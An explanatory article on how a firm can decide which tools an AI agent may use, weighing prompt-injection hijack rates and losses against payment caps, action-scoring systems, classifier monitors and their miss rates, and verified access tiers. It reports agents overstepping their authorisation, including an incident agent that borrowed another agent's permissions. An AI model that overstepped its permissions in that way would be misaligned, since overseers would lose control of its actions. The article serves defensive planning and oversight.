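A company that has set a limit on its yearly losses can use it to decide which tools an agent may have. Suppose a small firm wants an office assistant that reads the calendar, sends mail and pays invoices. In this invented example, the assistant encounters 200 prompt injections a year, 1% of them succeed, and the firm will accept an expected loss of $50,000 a year. The firm can then expect two hijacks a year and can afford to lose an average of $25,000 on each.

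| Tool | Loss per hijack | Expected loss per year | Within the limit alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | $500 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Send mail | $20,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Pay invoices | $250,000 | $500,000 | No |

The firm has three ways to make invoice payments acceptable:

- A $10,000 cap on payments would reduce the expected loss to $20,000.
- A check that stops 90% of bad payments would reduce it to $50,000, exactly the limit.
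- A model that obeyed only 0.1% of injections would also reduce it to $50,000, but the firm would have to run about 3,000 attacks without a success to confirm that rate.

With the check, a bad payment would get through about once in five years and cost $250,000. With the cap, there would be about two bad payments a year, each costing at most $10,000. A firm that couldn't survive losing $250,000 at once should choose the cap. The cap has to apply to the total the agent can pay out before a person reviews it, or a hijacked agent could make 25 payments of $10,000. In its calculation, the firm should use the loss from the worst outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required, which OpenAI's security guide for businesses calls the "maximum completed effect".

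### Granting several tools together

A set of tools can exceed the loss limit even if each tool is within it. The three tools together have an expected loss of $61,000 a year with the payment cap alone, or $91,000 with the 90% check alone. If the firm uses both, payments add only $2,000 and the total is $43,000, which is within the limit.

Even this sum can be too low, because a hijacker can combine tools. He can use the calendar to find out when the finance director is on a flight, then email staff a payment request that nobody can check with her. Reading the calendar costs the firm far more than $500 if the hijacker can also send mail. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination as well as separately, such as access to sensitive data together with the ability to send messages outside the company.

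A new tool can also expose the agent to more attacks. If the invoices brought another 100 injections a year, the firm should expect three hijacks instead of two, and the total would rise from $43,000 to $64,500. The firm has to recalculate the total whenever it adds a tool.

The 1% success rate is uncertain too. If it came from 10 successes in 1,000 test attacks, the true rate could be as high as 1.8%, which would put the expected loss from sending mail alone at $72,000. A cautious firm would let the assistant draft mail but not send it until a larger test had narrowed the range.

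### Published rules for granting access

Levels of autonomy, such as the four that Shahriar and colleagues distinguish, describe how much an agent does before a person approves it. They don't determine which level is safe for which task. The firm might let its assistant read the calendar at level 3 and pay invoices only at level 2, but it would have to justify that choice on other grounds.

Action tiers sort actions by the damage they can do. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tools that only read or search run freely. So do edits inside the user's project, because the user can reverse them. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier that decides whether to allow it.

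Reversibility is a good guide for deciding which edits an agent may make, but a poor one for deciding what it may read. OpenAI points out that reading changes nothing, yet a company can't always undo a disclosure. Unrestricted read access therefore makes more sense for a programmer's own project than for a mailbox. OpenAI's guide treats three kinds of action as consequential: changes to live systems, movement of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions. For each, the guide calls for an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery plan.

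The guide also describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may both be permitted, but the agent would be committing the company to a contract nobody had asked for. A payment cap wouldn't prevent this, so the company also has to define the agent's task.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, offers a simpler method. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, asks four questions about any proposed agent:

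- What untrusted content does it read?
- What can it do, and on whose behalf?
- How much harm could it do if it went wrong?
- Can the company see what it does?

These questions cover every part of the firm's calculation except the attack success rate. Untrusted content determines how many attacks the agent meets, the agent's actions and their potential harm determine the loss, and monitoring affects how many hijacks someone stops in time. Clinton says that attack success rates are falling but aren't zero, and he doesn't set a rate that an agent must meet. He advises granting the narrowest ability that still completes the task, starting with a small group of users, and expanding after watching the results.

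NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advise planning for a model that attackers can hijack. This advice is also based mainly on the consequences of a hijacking, so a company can follow it without measuring a failure rate.

### Scores for individual actions

Researchers have proposed scoring each action just before it runs, so that only doubtful ones need a further check. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, first compare an agent's proposed action with a plan drawn from the user's request. If the two match, the action runs. Otherwise, the system calculates a score:

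score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

The first three terms measure whether the action is relevant to the request, whether the task needs it, and how reliable its source is. The researchers set the risk of each tool by hand, at 0.1 for reading a file, 0.5 for sending an email, and 1.0 for transferring money. The system approves an action that scores at least 0.8, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between.

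If the first three terms are all 0.85, reading a file scores 0.855, sending an email 0.815 and transferring money 0.765. The system approves the first two and asks the user about the transfer. If those terms are all 0.9, it approves the transfer too, whatever the amount. The risk term lowers the score for transferring money by only 0.09 compared with reading a file, but in the firm's calculation a hijacked payment costs 500 times as much as a hijacked calendar. The score mainly indicates whether an action belongs to the task, so the firm would still need its payment cap.

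SIEVE reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.9% on a benchmark of 320 attacks and completed 97.5% of harmless tasks. When an attacker model had access to the scoring rule and rewrote each injection once, the rate rose to 7.5%. In all 19 attacks that succeeded in the main test, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as a calendar event. The attacker had replaced those instructions, and SIEVE had no genuine version to compare them with.

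*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates what a tool can do in general from how dangerous a particular call looks. It combines the two into a score, and a deployer can set thresholds for allowing, escalating or blocking calls. In a test on prompt injections of a kind missing from the training data, the combined score achieved 0.439 at ranking dangerous calls above safe ones, where 1 is perfect. The best rating based on the tool alone achieved 0.380. Up to 36% of the calls were high-risk, so a random order could have achieved about 0.36. The score may help reviewers decide what to look at first, but it is too weak to be the only basis for deciding what an agent may do.

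Both teams acknowledge that neither score is the probability that an attack will succeed. None of the rules described here grants a tool because a measured failure rate is below a set level. Judging the consequences is a reasonable starting point, because companies usually know more about what a payment could cost than about how often an attack will succeed. But a company that relies on judgement alone can't tell how much extra access a more resistant model would justify.

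### How well people and programs approve actions

The firm's 90% check could be a person or another program. Developers of coding agents have measured both, because their products used to constantly interrupt users to ask for permission.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

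The testers worked in a test environment, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its own product. Still, the gap is too large for a company to assume that an approval button makes an agent safe.

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so the two together would have missed 110.

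Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. Anthropic withholds these so that neither an agent nor an injection can get the classifier to approve an action by arguing for it. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, is a separate agent that reviews actions only when the coding agent asks to leave its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Auto-review catches dangerous actions. The table gives the corresponding miss rates for both systems. All of these figures come from the developers, although Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied one set of attacks.

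| System | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, early version | 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped | 17% |
| Auto mode, early version | 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped | 9.7% |
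| Auto-review | Prompt injections that run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | The same, plus deletion and tampering | 9.8% |

The 17% figure is for agents that overstepped without an attacker. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test of 128 requests that were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised. Automatic approval therefore seems to work much better when the user's instructions are clear.

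Miss rates also differ between a developer's own tests and outside ones. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. Auto-review and its sandbox stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 99.3% in OpenAI's test. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

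None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models running auto mode. But the latest Claude models had also resisted 99.9% of the attacks without it, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much auto mode adds. The test also covered only 72 scenarios, so the true share of similar scenarios in which an attack works could still be about 4%.

If these results carried over to invoices, a human approver who caught 13.6% of bad payments would leave the firm with an expected loss of $432,000 a year. An automatic approver that caught 89% would reduce the expected loss to $55,000, slightly above the limit. The comparison is rough, because an accountant with a purchase order has better evidence than a programmer glancing at a command. The firm should measure its own approvers by adding fake invoices to their work.

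People may also do better with fewer, more meaningful decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The difference may partly reflect disagreement about how to do the work, but it shows that users don't approve everything by habit. Automatic review can reduce the number of decisions people have to make. In an example from OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. Auto-review denied seven, the agent found a safer route in four of them, and a person had to decide only the other three. For payments that still need a person's approval, the firm should show the amount and the payee rather than only ask for permission to use the payment tool.

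OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation warns that the system is "not a deterministic security guarantee". Anthropic likewise recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. An automatic approver can therefore reduce the number of bad payments the firm makes, but a cap must limit the size of those that get through.

### Access by verified identity

Payment caps and approvals mostly protect against prompt injection. When the user is the attacker, a developer can instead limit who gets dangerous abilities. Some security work, such as breaking into a system to test it, is legitimate only if the system's owner has authorised it. A classifier usually can't tell from the request whether the owner has. At the relaunch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected to block such work until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

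Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced those controls in October, in three tiers covering Claude Mythos 5.1 and other models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who qualifies and how Claude Opus 5.5 performed under each tier's safeguards. The test used ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each.

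| Access | Who may qualify | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | Anyone | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Security teams, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

A third tier, Specialized Access, is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the model completes 68% of the test under Red Team Access and 67.6% with no safeguards. Red Team Access still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but for the operations in this test, Anthropic relies almost entirely on vetting its customers and monitoring what they do.

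OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a similar jump between tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many advanced cyber requests each option completes:

- 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary access;
- 2.0% for the same model under Daybreak Blue, the tier for most defenders;
- 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model, under Daybreak Red.

Applicants go through identity checks and sign legal statements about how they will use the model. OpenAI also monitors them, and since September it has required individuals to log in with a hardware security key, which makes an approved account harder to steal.

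OpenAI set tighter limits on GPT-6 Astra, which it considers its first model with critical cyber abilities. It reserved the model's advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue customers to follow (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

Verified access reduces the number of malicious users but lets each of them do more. Suppose 1% of malicious users get past the public safeguards, while every malicious user with verified access succeeds. Verified access is then safer per user only if malicious users are less than a hundredth as common among verified customers as among the public. To check this, a developer would need to know how many approved accounts later turn out to be fraudulent or stolen.

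Verifying the user also does nothing to stop prompt injection. A trustworthy security analyst's agent still reads malware and suspicious web pages, some of which contain instructions for AI systems. If an injection hijacks the agent, the attacker controls a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. OpenAI therefore advises Daybreak customers to keep these agents away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and to turn on Auto-review.

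### When to withdraw access

The firm sets permissions based on its estimates of how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do, so it needs to reconsider those permissions when either estimate changes.

With all three tools switched on and the payment cap and 90% check in place, each hijack costs the firm an average of $21,500. If a new attack technique raised the success rate from 1% to 60%, the firm would suffer about two hijacks a week and lose about $50,000 each week, which is its limit for the whole year. Clinton cites a survey in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. A response that slow would cost the firm about $475,000. The firm therefore needs a way to switch off mail and payments on the day it learns of the technique. It could leave the calendar on, at a cost of about $1,200 a week, if the agent had no other way to send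 data out.

OpenAI warns that an update can let a read-only connection change records or send data somewhere new. It recommends blocking any new function until its owner has reviewed it. Otherwise the agent could gain a permission that nobody in the company decided to grant.

Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to security incidents. In November 2025, the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived, then asked a second agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm resulted. But the agent had found a way to use another agent's permissions, and a hijacker might have used the same route.

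A new model can also be easier to hijack. *NetInjectBench* found that safety instructions that work on one model may fail on another. The firm's 1% attack success rate may therefore not hold after a change of model, so the firm should withdraw the agent's ability to make payments until it has repeated the test.

With its current tools, the firm would exceed its limit if the success rate rose above about 1.2%. A test of 1,000 attacks can't reliably distinguish 1.2% from 1%, so the firm would find out too late. It should either grant less than the calculation allows or run much larger tests.

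Withdrawing an agent's access requires both stopping its work and cancelling its credentials, including any it has already passed to other services, because neither step accomplishes the other. OpenAI advises companies to prepare for both and to practise them before giving an agent broad autonomy.

Some agents also lose autonomy automatically. Auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If OpenAI's monitor detects possibly unauthorised behaviour by Astra in ChatGPT, it pauses the task and asks the user to review it. In the same situation, a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

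A company can also lose access to a model through no fault of its own. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the US export order of June 2026, some early testers of Claude Mythos, including Cisco, kept their preview access while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it. A firm that pays its invoices through an agent needs another way to pay them in case it loses access.

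### Do strict limits make people less safe?

Some security specialists argue that strict limits backfire because users switch to tools with no limits. Clinton says refusing requests for agents leads employees to connect their own, which the company can't monitor and generally can't switch off. Trębacz and colleagues found users of OpenAI's coding agent turning off its restrictions or writing exceptions so broad that they had much the same effect. Anthropic says 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

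Suppose the firm replaced its current permissions, which have an expected loss of $43,000 a year, with stricter ones that would reduce it to $10,000. If a tenth of the work then moved to personal agents with all three tools and no cap or check, those agents would lose about $54,000 a year and the remaining work about $9,000. The stricter rules would therefore increase the total expected loss by almost half, to about $63,000.

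Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents, so they have a commercial interest in this objection. The evidence about coding tools also comes from products that let users turn the restrictions off. An accounts clerk can't give a personal agent access to the company's bank account if the bank requires a second person to approve each payment. The objection is therefore stronger against frequent prompts and blanket refusals than against caps, which don't interrupt anyone until a payment exceeds them.

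Verified access can have the same problem. Red Team applications may take a few weeks, and individual researchers can't apply. A researcher who is turned away can use an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which no developer monitors.

Loose limits have the opposite problem, because outsiders may bear some of the losses. If each hijack through the mail tool also leaked a client's files and cost the client $30,000, the expected loss from sending mail would rise from $40,000 to $100,000 a year, twice the limit.

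OpenAI says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, but that principle doesn't compensate clients who never learn where the leak came from. The firm should therefore include outsiders' losses in the cost of each hijack. It could then still let the assistant read the calendar and draft mail freely, but it would have to restrict who can receive messages containing a client's files.
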